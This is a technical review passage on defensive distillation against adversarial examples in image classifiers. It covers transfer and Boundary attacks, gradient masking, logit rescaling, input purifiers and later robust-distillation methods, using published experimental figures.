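A transfer attack does not use the distilled network's gradient. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) tried this on distilled networks in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Four of them had been among the five researchers who introduced the defence.

Their attacker sees only the class that the target network assigns to each submitted image, and has no large training set. The attacker begins with a small collection of images, such as ten of each digit, and asks the target network to label them. A substitute network learns from these labels. The attacker then creates new images by moving each existing one a short way in the direction that most changes the substitute's score for its assigned class:

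$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x S_{c}(x)\big)$$

Here $S_c$ is the substitute's output for the class $c$ that the target network gave to $x$, and $\lambda$ is the step size. The target network labels the new images, the attacker retrains the substitute on the larger set, and the cycle repeats. Each round adds images where the substitute's output changes quickly, so its decision boundaries become similar to the target's. Finally, the attacker runs FGSM on the substitute and submits the resulting images to the target.

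Papernot and colleagues distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100 and attacked each one with FGSM over a range of $\epsilon$. The defence worked when they computed FGSM on the distilled network itself, but FGSM computed on the substitute was "successful regardless of the distillation temperature". They plot the success rates but give no numbers for them in the text.

An attacker who can read the target network knows everything that a black-box attacker could learn, and more. If FGSM nevertheless does better through a substitute, the target's own gradient must be misleading or missing. The same paper contains a useful comparison with adversarial training on FGSM examples. The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples that fooled the adversarially trained MNIST networks:

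| $\epsilon$ in training | $\epsilon$ in the attack | FGSM on the network itself | FGSM through a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

After training with $\epsilon = 0.15$, the network looks much safer under direct attack than it is. After training with $\epsilon = 0.3$, attacking through the substitute is barely more effective than attacking directly at 0.3 and clearly less effective at 0.4, as one would expect if the network had really become harder to fool with FGSM. Distilled networks resemble the network trained with $\epsilon = 0.15$, since direct attacks on them fail but attacks through a substitute succeed.

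Papernot and colleagues therefore put defensive distillation in a category they call gradient masking. They suppose that distillation reduces the gradients close to the training images, which protects against infinitesimal changes but not against changes of the size that FGSM makes. Carlini and Wagner instead blame rounding in a saturated softmax. The substitute attack would succeed under either explanation, so its success doesn't show which is right. Under both, adversarial examples exist within the attacker's limit, but the distilled network's own gradient fails to reveal them.

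The experiment is less suited to measuring a moderate gain in distance. Fooling a distilled network might require an $\epsilon$ of 0.25, compared with 0.2 for an ordinary one, and FGSM through a substitute would still succeed against both at 0.3.

### High-confidence transfer

Carlini and Wagner ran a transfer test in which the attacker can vary the strength of the adversarial examples. The parameter $\kappa$ in their attack makes the optimiser continue until the target class's logit exceeds every other by $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 20$, the first network assigns the target class at least 485 million times the probability of any other class. An example that the first network misclassifies so strongly should also lie well past the corresponding boundary in a second network, even if that boundary is in a slightly different place.

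They first trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training data. The share of adversarial examples that transferred from one to the other grew steadily with $\kappa$, to nearly 100% at $\kappa = 20$. They then replaced the second network with one distilled at $T = 100$. Adversarial examples still transferred, but the success rate reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$.

The attack broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradient, but it needed twice the $\kappa$ needed against an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner call this difference interesting but do not explain it. The distilled network might resist somewhat larger perturbations, in line with the modest increase in distance on MNIST. Or its boundaries may be just as close to the images but in different places from the ordinary network's, so that an example needs a wider margin to cross both. The perturbation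 sizes at $\kappa = 20$ and $\kappa = 40$ would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper gives only the transfer rates. A larger $\kappa$ does not directly imply a larger distance, because $\kappa$ measures the first network's logits rather than the change to the image.

### The Boundary Attack

A third group, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, introduced the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The attack uses no gradients and needs only the class that the network predicts. It starts with a large perturbation and makes it smaller, which reverses the usual order.

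The untargeted version starts from random noise that the network assigns to a class other than the original image's correct one. In each round, the attack tries a random step that keeps the distance to the original the same. If the network's answer is still wrong, the attack tries a small step towards the original. It keeps a step only if the answer stays wrong. The image therefore moves along the decision boundary and gets closer to the original. The attack adjusts its step sizes to the shape of the boundary and stops when it can get no closer.

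The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted class, which temperature does not change, so it works the same way at $T = 1$ and $T = 100$. Saturation and underflow do not impede it either, as long as the network still returns a class. But it requires many more queries. On ResNet-50, a large photograph classifier, it needed about 1.2 million forward passes per image, compared with 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

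Brendel and colleagues applied it to distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which they trained with Carlini and Wagner's code. Their score is the median, over 1,000 images, of the squared $L_2$ distance divided by the number of input values. It rose from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on MNIST and from 0.0000056 to 0.000013 on CIFAR-10. Since the score uses squared distances, the distances themselves grew by its square root, which is 8% on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10. The increases can be set beside those from Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attack:

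| Attack | Increase in $L_2$ distance, MNIST | Increase in $L_2$ distance, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit-based, easiest target | 25% | 112% |
| Logit-based, random target | 25% | 82% |
| Logit-based, hardest target | 12% | 80% |
| Boundary Attack, any wrong class | 8% | 52% |

Brendel and colleagues describe the perturbations as "fairly similar" in size and conclude that distillation does not significantly increase robustness. This is clearly right for MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they found a sizeable relative increase from a tiny starting point, as Carlini and Wagner did. On a scale of 0 to 1, the typical change per colour value rose from 0.0024 to 0.0036, which is still less than one brightness level out of 255.

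The Boundary Attack and the logit-based attack work very differently but both show an increase in distance on CIFAR-10, so the increase is unlikely to be caused by Carlini and Wagner's optimiser. It is less certain that defensive distillation would produce the increase in general, since both results come from the same code and training settings. The size of the increase is also uncertain, because the Boundary Attack distances are medians, while the logit-based distances are averages, which a few difficult images can raise, and all the distances are upper bounds.

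The same experiment included FGSM with no fixed perturbation limit, searching for the smallest $\epsilon$ that worked on each image. It found adversarial examples on both ordinary networks, at about 3.4 times the Boundary Attack's distance on MNIST and twice its distance on CIFAR-10, but it failed on both distilled networks. A distant boundary cannot easily explain this failure, because FGSM's perturbation had no fixed limit and the Boundary Attack found examples nearby. FGSM evidently lacked a usable direction. This result may not fully apply to the usual attack, which moves the image along the sign of the gradient. The formula that Brendel and colleagues give uses the gradient itself, and if their software did the same, a very small gradient would have been enough to stop the attack.

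### What the defence's designers had claimed

Papernot and colleagues had not expected attackers to gain much from knowing about the defence, since they considered existing attacks close to optimal. They added that defensive distillation "should lead to strictly better models" by raising the network's confidence over much of its input space.

The attacks were far from optimal even on ordinary networks. To reach a random target class on an undistilled MNIST network, JSMA changed 56 pixels on average when it used the logits and 45 when it used the softmax output. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 16. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 58 and 110 pixels for JSMA and 13 for their attack. A defence could therefore stop JSMA without stopping a better attack. An attacker who knew about distillation could also adapt by dividing the logits by $T$. In their 2016 note, Carlini and Wagner advised anyone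 who sees an attack fail on a new defence to find out why, since the reason may be superficial.

Papernot and McDaniel, two of the defence's designers, later accepted both criticisms. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), they write that attackers can now evade the original method by transferring adversarial examples from an undefended network or by using optimisation attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's. They attribute the success of the optimisation attacks to gradient masking, and explain that distillation destroys the gradients that FGSM and JSMA need "instead of reducing the model's error". They also mention the original method's "numerical instabilities", which they tried to remove in a revised version that keeps the temperature at 1.

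## Training, inference and deployment: where the defence acts

Any protection that defensive distillation gives, real or apparent, operates at inference. FGSM and iterative FGSM attack trained networks, and Papernot and McDaniel measured the fall in FGSM's success rate on networks that had completed their training. When Papernot and colleagues compared training temperatures, they set the softmax temperature back to 1 before every attack and noted that "temperature only matters during training". This does not mean that the defence protects a network only during training.

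Papernot and colleagues did not design defensive distillation to protect the training process. They excluded training-time attacks from their study and left them to future work. The procedure has no step that would detect tampered training data. If an attacker adds mislabelled images to the training set, the teacher learns from them and may pass the error on to the distilled network through the soft labels.

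Changing the temperature at inference does not change the predicted class, but it does change the gradient. Carlini and Wagner attribute FGSM's failure to the difference between the training and inference temperatures. Training at a high temperature inflates the logits, and they stay inflated when the temperature is lowered for inference. An attacker could still get a usable gradient from a distilled network kept at its training temperature.

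### What is confined to training

The temperature is above 1 only while the two networks train and while the teacher produces the soft labels. The factor $1/T$, on which Papernot and colleagues based their sensitivity argument, therefore reduces the Jacobian only during those stages. After training, a distilled network differs from an ordinary one only in its weights. The two have the same layers and number of parameters, and run the same code. Someone inspecting them could still tell them apart by the size of their logits, which Carlini and Wagner found to be about 83 times larger in the distilled network.

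Papernot and colleagues designed defensive distillation to add computation during training rather than at inference. They reasoned that users notice a slow classifier, whereas the developer does the extra training only once.

Papernot and colleagues argue that the distilled weights give the deployed network a smoother function that only training can produce, while their critics argue that the weights mostly make its logits larger. Logits can be scaled without retraining, so if the critics are right, multiplying an undistilled network's logits by a constant should have the same effect on FGSM.

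### Changing the temperature of a deployed model

An operator who wants to protect an ordinary classifier already in service, without retraining it, can adjust only one part of defensive distillation, the temperature. Changing the temperature divides the logits by a different positive number, which never reorders them, so every adversarial example still works and the distance from each image to the nearest one stays the same.

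The gradient does change. Take the ordinary network with logits 5, 1 and 0 for classes A, B and C, and a network distilled at $T = 100$ whose logits are exactly 100 times as large:

| Network | Temperature at inference | Logits after division | Gradient for untargeted FGSM, 32-bit | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 5, 1, 0 | usable | 97.6% |
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 500, 100, 0 | zero | 100% |
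| Ordinary | 100 | 0.05, 0.01, 0 | usable | 34.3% |
| Distilled | 1 | 500, 100, 0 | zero | 100% |
| Distilled | 100 | 5, 1, 0 | usable | 97.6% |

Running the ordinary network at a temperature of 0.01 multiplies its logits by 100. FGSM then gets a zero gradient, as it does from the distilled network, even though the ordinary network has not been retrained and every adversarial example still fools it. An operator who reported only FGSM's success rate could present this as a successful defence.

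The last row shows what happens if the temperature is kept high in deployment. An operator could easily make this mistake, since a high temperature seems to be what protects the network. Keeping it high applies the same correction that Carlini and Wagner used in their attack, so the attacker no longer has to make it.

Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that multiplying any classifier $g$ by a constant $\alpha > 0$ leaves its decisions unchanged, but a large enough $\alpha$ pushes the probability of the correct class to 1 and the computed gradient to zero. They tested the reverse on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, attacking it with 100 steps of PGD at $\epsilon = 0.031$, first as it was and then with its logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original network, almost every component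 of the cross-entropy gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone made the attack much more effective.

The error can be large. On the full test set, the network classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. Croce and Hein ran six versions of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, and each left exactly 78.94% of the images correctly classified, although the largest step size was 20 times the smallest. A zero gradient would produce this result, since step size doesn't matter if the step has no direction. When they replaced cross-entropy with the difference between two logits, the strongest version of PGD left only 40.21% correctly classified. Atzmon and colleagues had themselves reported 43.17%, so they had not mistaken the vanished gradient for robustness.

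Croce and Hein also attacked Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at almost the same perturbation limit. Accuracy under the best PGD attack was 44.81% with cross-entropy and 45.77% with the logit difference, so the choice of loss hardly matters when the gradient is sound.

Croce and Hein also proposed a loss that no rescaling can affect:

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{rival}} - z_{\text{correct}}}{z_{\text{first}} - z_{\text{third}}}$$

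The loss subtracts the highest wrong-class logit from the correct class's logit, divides the result by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, and reverses the sign. With logits of 5, 1 and 0 and A as the correct class, where A has the logit of 5, the loss is $-4/5$. Multiplying all three logits by 100 gives $-400/500$, which is the same value. An attacker who uses this loss doesn't need to know whether a network is distilled, at what temperature, or whether an operator has multiplied its logits.

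Training can also disturb the gradient without a change in temperature. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examines adversarial training that gives some images more weight in the loss than others. The paper attributes the method's apparent robustness partly to subtle gradient masking, which is hard to detect unless the attacker rescales the logits. It adds that rescaling is not an optimal attack, because the attacker has to search for a good scale.

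Multiplying an ordinary network's logits does not reproduce every effect observed in distilled networks. Rescaling cannot move adversarial examples farther away, but in distilled networks on CIFAR-10 their distances grew by half or more under both the Boundary Attack and Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attack. Rescaling also cannot stop the original JSMA, which works on the logits and ranks pixels the same way at any scale. If FGSM still fails after the attacker divides a distilled network's logits by $T$, rescaling cannot explain that either. If these effects come from distillation, they come from retraining, so lowering the temperature alone would not produce them.

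### What a deployer needs

Defensive distillation needs a classifier with a softmax or another output that can be given a temperature. It also needs the training images, because the teacher has to label them, and at least two complete training runs. Someone must then be able to replace the weights of the deployed model.

In practice, defensive distillation may take more than two training runs. Papernot and colleagues write that defenders have to find a good temperature by experiment, balancing resistance to attack against accuracy, and each further temperature tried takes another two runs. They settled on $T = 20$ for MNIST. They also advise against training for too long, because they found that the gradients available to an attacker grow as a network overfits. They give no figures for this, and one would expect the opposite from saturation alone, since longer training usually makes the logits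 larger and the gradient smaller.

A customer who sends images to a company's model through an API cannot apply defensive distillation to it, because the customer has neither the weights nor the training data. The customer could train a new network on the probabilities the model returns, but the company's model would be as vulnerable as before.

A company that offers its model through an API could distil the model, but it would gain little from hiding the gradient, because the API doesn't reveal it anyway. Attackers instead train a substitute, as Papernot, Jha and colleagues did, or search using only the model's answers. NIST reports that recent attacks of the second kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a "considerable success rate" for its black-box attack on distilled networks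 and 100% for a white-box one. Hiding the gradient may still hinder attackers who estimate it by changing an image slightly and watching the returned probabilities. If these are always 1 and 0, the attacker learns nothing from them and has to use another method.

A user who downloads a pretrained model has the weights but often not the training data. Even with the data, using that model as the teacher to skip the first training run would not give the same defence if the model was trained at an ordinary temperature, as it probably was. Defensive distillation trains the teacher at a high temperature. If the downloaded model's logits are 5, 1 and 0, its soft labels at $T = 100$ are 0.343, 0.330 and 0.327. A second network that matches these labels at $T = 100$ also ends up with logits 5, 1 and 0, up to a constant added to all three. At $T = 1$, its softmax is no more saturated than the original's,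 so FGSM works on it as usual. The new network might still benefit from the soft labels, but it would lack the large logits that make the attack fail.

Katzir and Elovici found that a single network trained on hard labels at a high temperature was about as resistant as a fully distilled one. If this also holds for a network that starts from ordinary weights, a user could continue training a downloaded model at a high temperature, without a teacher. The logits would have to grow many times over, and progress might be slow because the factor $1/T$ also shrinks the gradient on each logit. The resulting model would have gradient masking but perhaps no other protection.

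If a developer publishes the weights of a distilled network, an attacker can recover the gradient by running their own copy at the training temperature.

Quantisation stores a network's weights, and often its intermediate results, with fewer bits, commonly as 8-bit integers, to save memory and time. It normally changes the logits only slightly, so quantising an ordinary network does not give it the logits of a distilled one. A deployer who wants both quantisation and distillation has to distil first, then quantise and test again, because the rounding shifts the decision boundaries slightly.

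Quantisation can also make the gradient useless to an attacker, because a rounding function is flat between its jumps and so has zero derivative almost everywhere. An attacker can get around this by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient, or by crafting adversarial examples on an unquantised copy and using them against the quantised model.

Low precision also makes saturation worse. Papernot and colleagues computed in 32-bit numbers. If the software computes the softmax in the 16-bit "half-precision" format, where the smallest positive number is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, the error for a wrong class becomes zero once its logit is about 17 below the top one. With logits of 100, 20 and 0, as in the distillation example at $T = 20$, the gradient is distorted in 32-bit arithmetic but exactly zero in half precision. None of this restricts an attacker who has the weights, because the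 attacker can load them in 64-bit format whatever the deployer uses.

### Run time and reported confidence

At inference, distillation costs nothing in time or memory, but it does change the confidence that users see. In Papernot and colleagues' CIFAR-10 averages, which count wrong answers as zero, most of the rise came between training temperatures of 2 and 10:

| Training temperature | Average confidence |
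|---|---|
| 1 | 71.85% |
| 2 | 71.99% |
| 5 | 78.05% |
| 10 | 80.77% |
| 20 | 81.06% |

On MNIST, confidence was already near 99% at every temperature, so the same test was inconclusive.

At $T = 20$ the network's confidence was close to 1 whenever its answer was right, but the average doesn't measure its confidence when it was wrong. Larger logits should raise confidence in wrong answers too, since the softmax doesn't depend on which answers are correct.

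The larger logits matter when a system uses confidence to decide which images a person should check. Suppose an ordinary network gives an ambiguous image logits of 1, 0.8 and 0. Its confidence in the top class is 46%, so a system that refers everything below 90% to a person would refer this image. With logits 100 times as large, the confidence is above 99.9999% and the system would not refer it. Higher confidence is an advantage only if the network is also right more often. Papernot and colleagues saw it as an advantage, but the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network had risen by less than half a percentage point.

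The deployer could correct this by computing the displayed confidence from $z/T$ instead of $z$, which would bring the 46% back. But this would also give informative probabilities to an attacker who estimates gradients from an API's output. To the extent that the defence relies on saturation, it hides the same information that makes confidence useful to an honest user.

### Defences that run at inference

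An operator who cannot retrain a model can still change its inputs. In input purification, a separate program $g$ processes each image $x$ before it reaches the classifier $f$, to try to remove the attacker's changes. The system then computes $f(g(x))$. Unlike changing the temperature, purification can alter the predicted class, because the classifier receives a different image. It can be used with any pretrained classifier, and even an API customer could purify images before sending them.

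In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested purifiers that compress an image and then reconstruct it. One of their attacks was backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real purifier forwards but computes the gradient through a simpler replacement. The replacement can be the identity function, which treats the purifier as if it did nothing, or a neural network trained to imitate the purifier. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 photograph classifier at $\epsilon = 4/255$ with two purifiers: Hyperprior, which is designed to keep the reconstruction close to the original, and a CRDR setting that also makes it look realistic by generating plausible detail.

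| Gradient used by the attacker | Hyperprior | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.73% | 61.72% |
| Classifier alone | 48.76% | 59.80% |
| Purifier and classifier | 78.84% | 35.88% |
| BPDA, identity | 10.94% | 56.36% |
| BPDA, imitation network | 0.98% | 47.62% |

Hyperprior shows the same pattern as a distilled network. An attack that uses its true gradient achieves nothing, one that ignores the purifier does much better, and one that uses an imitation of the purifier defeats it almost completely. Räber and colleagues also replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers. After 400 steps of PGD, accuracy was 79.22% with the random numbers and 78.92% with the real gradient, so the gradient contained almost no useful information. They found that the apparent success of another defence, repeated compression, was also largely due to gradient masking.

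For CRDR, by contrast, the true gradient gives the strongest attack in the table, and Räber and colleagues conclude that realism provides some robustness that isn't due to masking. Masking is probably not the main cause, but the protection is weaker than it looks in the table, because these attacks took only 10 steps. In a longer test on 5,000 images, CRDR's accuracy fell from 36.10% after 10 steps to 19.22% after 400. Realism still helped, since accuracy in the low-realism setting fell from 16.24% to 7.68%.

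Other purifiers use diffusion models, which are image generators that remove noise step by step. They are harder to evaluate because they are random and slow. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that randomness can mask the gradient, since each run gives a different one, and that attackers usually respond by averaging over many runs. It cites a thorough re-evaluation which found that earlier work had overestimated how much robustness these models add.

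The failure of an attack on a purifier therefore needs an explanation, as it does with distillation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why BPDA with the identity function fails against diffusion purifiers. The attack works on simple filters and JPEG compression because they change a clean image very little, so the identity is a good approximation. Diffusion purifiers considerably alter even clean images, which makes the approximation inaccurate. The paper also finds that purifiers rarely undo an attacker's changes and mostly smooth them into something more uniform.

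Unlike distillation, purification has to run on every image. Räber and colleagues report that CRDR takes 1.5 seconds to purify 100 images that the classifier handles in 0.5 seconds, so the whole system takes four times as long as the classifier alone. A diffusion purifier took more than an hour for the same number, an increase of over 7,200 times. Purification can also reduce accuracy on clean images, where high-realism CRDR scored 17 percentage points below Hyperprior. Räber and colleagues also found that putting CRDR in front of 11 classifiers that others had trained to be robust made every one less accurate.

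### The mitigations NIST lists

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks and defences notes that Carlini and Wagner's attack has been effective against defensive distillation. It lists adversarial training, formal verification and certified techniques such as randomised smoothing as the most promising ways to mitigate evasion attacks, and does not include defensive distillation among them.

Adversarial training, like defensive distillation, changes the network's weights during training. Formal verification is used to try to prove that no perturbation within a given limit can change a network's prediction. Randomised smoothing works at inference by adding random noise to the input and returning the class that the network predicts most often, which gives a provable guarantee for perturbations of limited $L_2$ size. NIST notes that adversarial training and randomised smoothing reduce accuracy, and that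 formal verification requires a great deal of computation.

Adversarial training and defensive distillation both act only during training, so an operator cannot add either to a running model. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models, however, and found that the most robust ones relied on variations of adversarial training. This method includes attacked images in the training data, so the network has to classify them correctly to lower its loss. In defensive distillation, neither network is trained on attacked images, and both can lower their loss by producing larger logits.

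## Changed forms of distillation that aim at lasting robustness

Later researchers still trained one network on another's outputs but changed what the second network learns. One design puts the teacher's uncertainty into the labels, another penalises the input gradient, and a third trains the distilled network on adversarial examples. If any of them produces real robustness, the network should also withstand attacks that don't depend on its own cross-entropy gradient.

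### An outlier class for uncertain images

Papernot and McDaniel's 2017 revision trains both networks at temperature 1, which removes the original cause of the inflated logits. It also gives the distilled network an extra outlier class for images unlike those in the training set. An attack now fails if the network still assigns the altered image its original class ("recovered") or puts it in the outlier class ("detected").

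The two had already worked on such a class with Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), where the network learned the class from adversarial examples. The revision needs no adversarial examples because it uses the teacher's uncertainty about ordinary training images.

Papernot and McDaniel measure this uncertainty with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons. Most networks use dropout only in training. Here the teacher keeps it on while classifying each training image $N$ times, so the logits vary from pass to pass. The uncertainty is their spread around the mean $\bar z_j$:

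$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\sum_{j}\big(z_j^m(x) - \bar z_j(x)\big)^2$$

For an image of class $l$, the new label $k(x)$ divides the probability between the correct class and the outlier class, and gives every other class zero:

$$k_l(x) = 1 - \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}, \qquad k_{\text{outlier}}(x) = \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest uncertainty of any image. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the value they used, an image with a tenth of the maximum uncertainty gets 0.91 for its correct class and 0.09 for the outlier class. The most uncertain image gets 0.1 and 0.9, so the network learns to reject it.

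The revised defence's labels no longer show which digits resemble each other, information that Papernot and colleagues had credited with much of the original defence's effect. For example, a 7 that resembles a 1 might get 0.6 for "7", 0.4 for "outlier" and 0 for "1".

To deal with very small perturbations, Papernot and McDaniel add a term to the training loss:

$$-\gamma \max\Big(\max_{j \neq l,\,\text{outlier}} z_j(x) - z_l(x),\; \kappa\Big)$$

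with $\gamma = 0.0005$ and $\kappa = 40$. As printed, this term is constant unless a wrong digit leads the correct one by more than 40, so it would hardly affect training. They probably meant to reward the network for a lead of the correct digit, up to 40.

They tested the revision on MNIST with a small convolutional network and 20 dropout passes per image. Accuracy on clean images was 97.28%, against 98.41% without the defence, and the network put fewer than 1% of clean images in the outlier class. On the undefended network, FGSM succeeded 90.8% of the time, JSMA 92.2%, and an optimisation attack from Carlini and Wagner 96.0%. They plot the defended network's rates as curves, and report that it handled a large fraction of the FGSM and JSMA images correctly when the perturbation's $L_2$ length was below 4, and did worse as perturbations grew. The optimisation attack still evaded the defence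 when the attack's confidence parameter was between 2 and 2.5.

An FGSM step that moves all 784 pixels by $\epsilon$ has an $L_2$ length of $28\epsilon$, so a length of 4 corresponds to an $\epsilon$ of about 0.14, or somewhat more if many pixels are already at the limit of their range. In 2016 the same two researchers tested the original defence at an $\epsilon$ of 0.3. The protection claimed for the revision therefore covers a smaller distance.

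Their evidence against gradient masking came from transfer attacks. They computed adversarial examples on the defended network itself and on surrogate networks with the same architecture and training data, some defended and some not. The misclassification rates were similar in every case, so the surrogates gave the attacker no advantage. By contrast, FGSM had failed when applied directly to the original distilled networks but succeeded through a substitute, which indicates gradient masking.

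The argument has some merit, but an attacker with a reliable gradient usually does better directly than through a surrogate, so equal rates could mean that the direct attack has lost part of its advantage. This may have happened with FGSM, because the untargeted loss gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, and in this network the outlier class will often be far more probable than any wrong digit. FGSM would then push the image mainly towards the outlier class, where the network detects it. An attacker who knew about the defence would leave that class out of the loss. Papernot and McDaniel made sure that JSMA and the optimisation attack aimed at real digits, but they mention no such change to FGSM. However, an undefended surrogate has no outlier class to distort the gradient, and its examples did no better.

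Carlini and Wagner ask anyone who proposes a defence to attack it directly with a strong method, and to show that high-confidence adversarial examples from an unprotected network fail to transfer to it. The revision's own designers ran a version of both tests, but they used only one easy dataset and called their evaluation preliminary.

### A penalty on the input gradient

Papernot and colleagues had considered penalising the input gradient but rejected the idea, partly because it makes training harder. Qu, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined such a penalty with distillation for networks that play Atari games. In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Here the network picks an action based on the last four frames of the game, and the attacker alters those frames. A survey by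 Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, classes the method as defensive distillation.

Qu and colleagues start from the gap $G(s)$ between the probability of the action $a^*$ that the teacher prefers and that of another action, given the frames $s$. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$G(s+\delta) \approx G(s) + \delta \cdot \nabla_s G(s)$$

and the network keeps its choice as long as the gap to every other action stays positive. Training should therefore make the gap large and its gradient small. The loss has a part for each aim:

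$$L = L_{\text{gap}} + \beta\,\left\|\frac{\partial L_{\text{gap}}}{\partial s}\right\|, \qquad L_{\text{gap}} = -\,\pi(a^*)^{\eta}\, H$$

where $\pi(a^*)$ is the distilled network's probability for the teacher's action and $H$ is the entropy of the other actions' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. $L_{\text{gap}}$ falls as the chosen action becomes more probable and as the others become equal to one another. The teacher supplies only the name of its preferred action. The loss contains no soft labels and no temperature.

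A high temperature reduces derivatives by dividing the logits, and the network can undo this by producing larger logits. The penalty acts on the gradient at the temperature used at inference, so a modest increase in the logits raises the penalty. But the gradient depends on the probabilities, so the penalty shrinks again when the softmax saturates. Suppose that the chosen action's logit is 1 higher than those of two equal rivals, and that a pixel raises the chosen action's logit at a rate of 1. With $\eta = 1/3$, that pixel contributes a derivative of 0.081 to the penalty. Doubling all the logits raises this to 0.091, but multiplying them by 10 cuts it to 0.00021. In all three cases the attacker has to change the pixel by the same amount to switch the action.

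A network can therefore reduce this loss by saturating as well as by becoming robust, and the first part of the loss pushes it towards larger leads. Qu and colleagues write that a small gradient gives attackers "weaker gradient information", which could also describe masking. They cite earlier work to argue that a larger gap alleviates the problem. But they measured the gap between probabilities, which also grows when a network only scales up its logits.

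The table gives average game scores. Qu and colleagues took the ordinary network's figures from earlier work, which used PGD with 10 steps and a limit of 1/255. They tested their own network with 50 steps and a limit of 3/255.

| Game | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, PGD | Distilled, no attack | Distilled, FGSM | Distilled, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 1,308 | 564 | 1,617 | 1,625 | 1,606 |
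| Boxing | 70.9 | 4.8 | 74.2 | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 33.9 | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 20.7 | 20.3 | 17.1 |
| Road Runner | 45,534 | 0 | 29,252 | 31,324 | 30,622 |

The distilled network's scores hardly change under attack, and the few that rise do so by less than the normal variation between games. These scores could come from a robust network or from one whose gradient is usually zero. PGD lowers the score on Pong, so the gradient must be usable there at least some of the time. All three attacks tested, FGSM, PGD and JSMA, use the network's own derivatives. Wu and colleagues warn that defensive distillation may leave networks open to attacks that use no gradient, but Qu and colleagues did not test such an attack.

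They varied the penalty's weight $\beta$ from 0.001 to 100, but did not remove the penalty altogether either. On Bank Heist, scores were stable for every value up to 1, so the gap term probably accounted for most of the robustness. On Road Runner, only the network trained with $\beta = 0.01$ withstood all the attacks, which suggests that the penalty mattered there. With $\beta = 100$, the Road Runner network's validation accuracy in imitating the teacher fell below 50%, which is broadly consistent with Papernot and colleagues' concern about training.

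### Adversarially robust distillation

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, brought attacked images into both stages. They first put the teacher $T$ through adversarial training. Then, for each training image $x$, they run 10 steps of PGD on the distilled network $S$ to find a perturbation $\delta$ of at most 8/255 that raises its loss as much as possible. The distilled network has to give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one:

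$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha t^2\, \text{KL}\big(S_\theta^t(x+\delta),\, T^t(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(S_\theta^t(x),\, y\big)\Big]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The factor $t^2$ makes up for the smaller gradients that the temperature $t$ causes. The second term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. Goldblum and colleagues usually drop this term by setting $\alpha = 1$.

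They also tried leaving out the adversarially trained teacher, the attacked images, or both, which shows what each contributes. The table gives results for MobileNetV2, a small network, on CIFAR-10, with ResNet18 teachers and a 20-step PGD attack.

| Teacher | Images for the distilled network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 84.18% | 44.61% |
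| Adversarially trained | Clean | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| Adversarially trained | Attacked | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| None (adversarial training) | Attacked | 80.50% | 46.90% |

Without adversarial examples at either stage, distillation gives no robustness. It doesn't even produce gradient masking, since PGD succeeds on every image. The temperature was 30, but the teacher had presumably trained at the ordinary temperature, so the logits stayed at their normal size. Goldblum and colleagues present this result as confirmation that defensive distillation fails, but it is weaker evidence than that because the logits weren't inflated as in the original procedure. The result also has no bearing on Papernot and McDaniel's revision.

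With an adversarially trained teacher, the distilled network reached 38.21% accuracy under attack without training on attacked images. The teacher scored 44.46%, so most of its robustness passed through soft labels on clean images. Temperature mattered little, with accuracy under PGD rising only from 35.44% at $t = 1$ to 38.65% at $t = 100$. When the distilled network also trained on attacked images, it did 3.3 percentage points better than adversarial training without a teacher. With an ordinary teacher, it did 2.3 points worse. Most of the robustness therefore comes from the adversarial examples, and a suitable teacher adds a little more.

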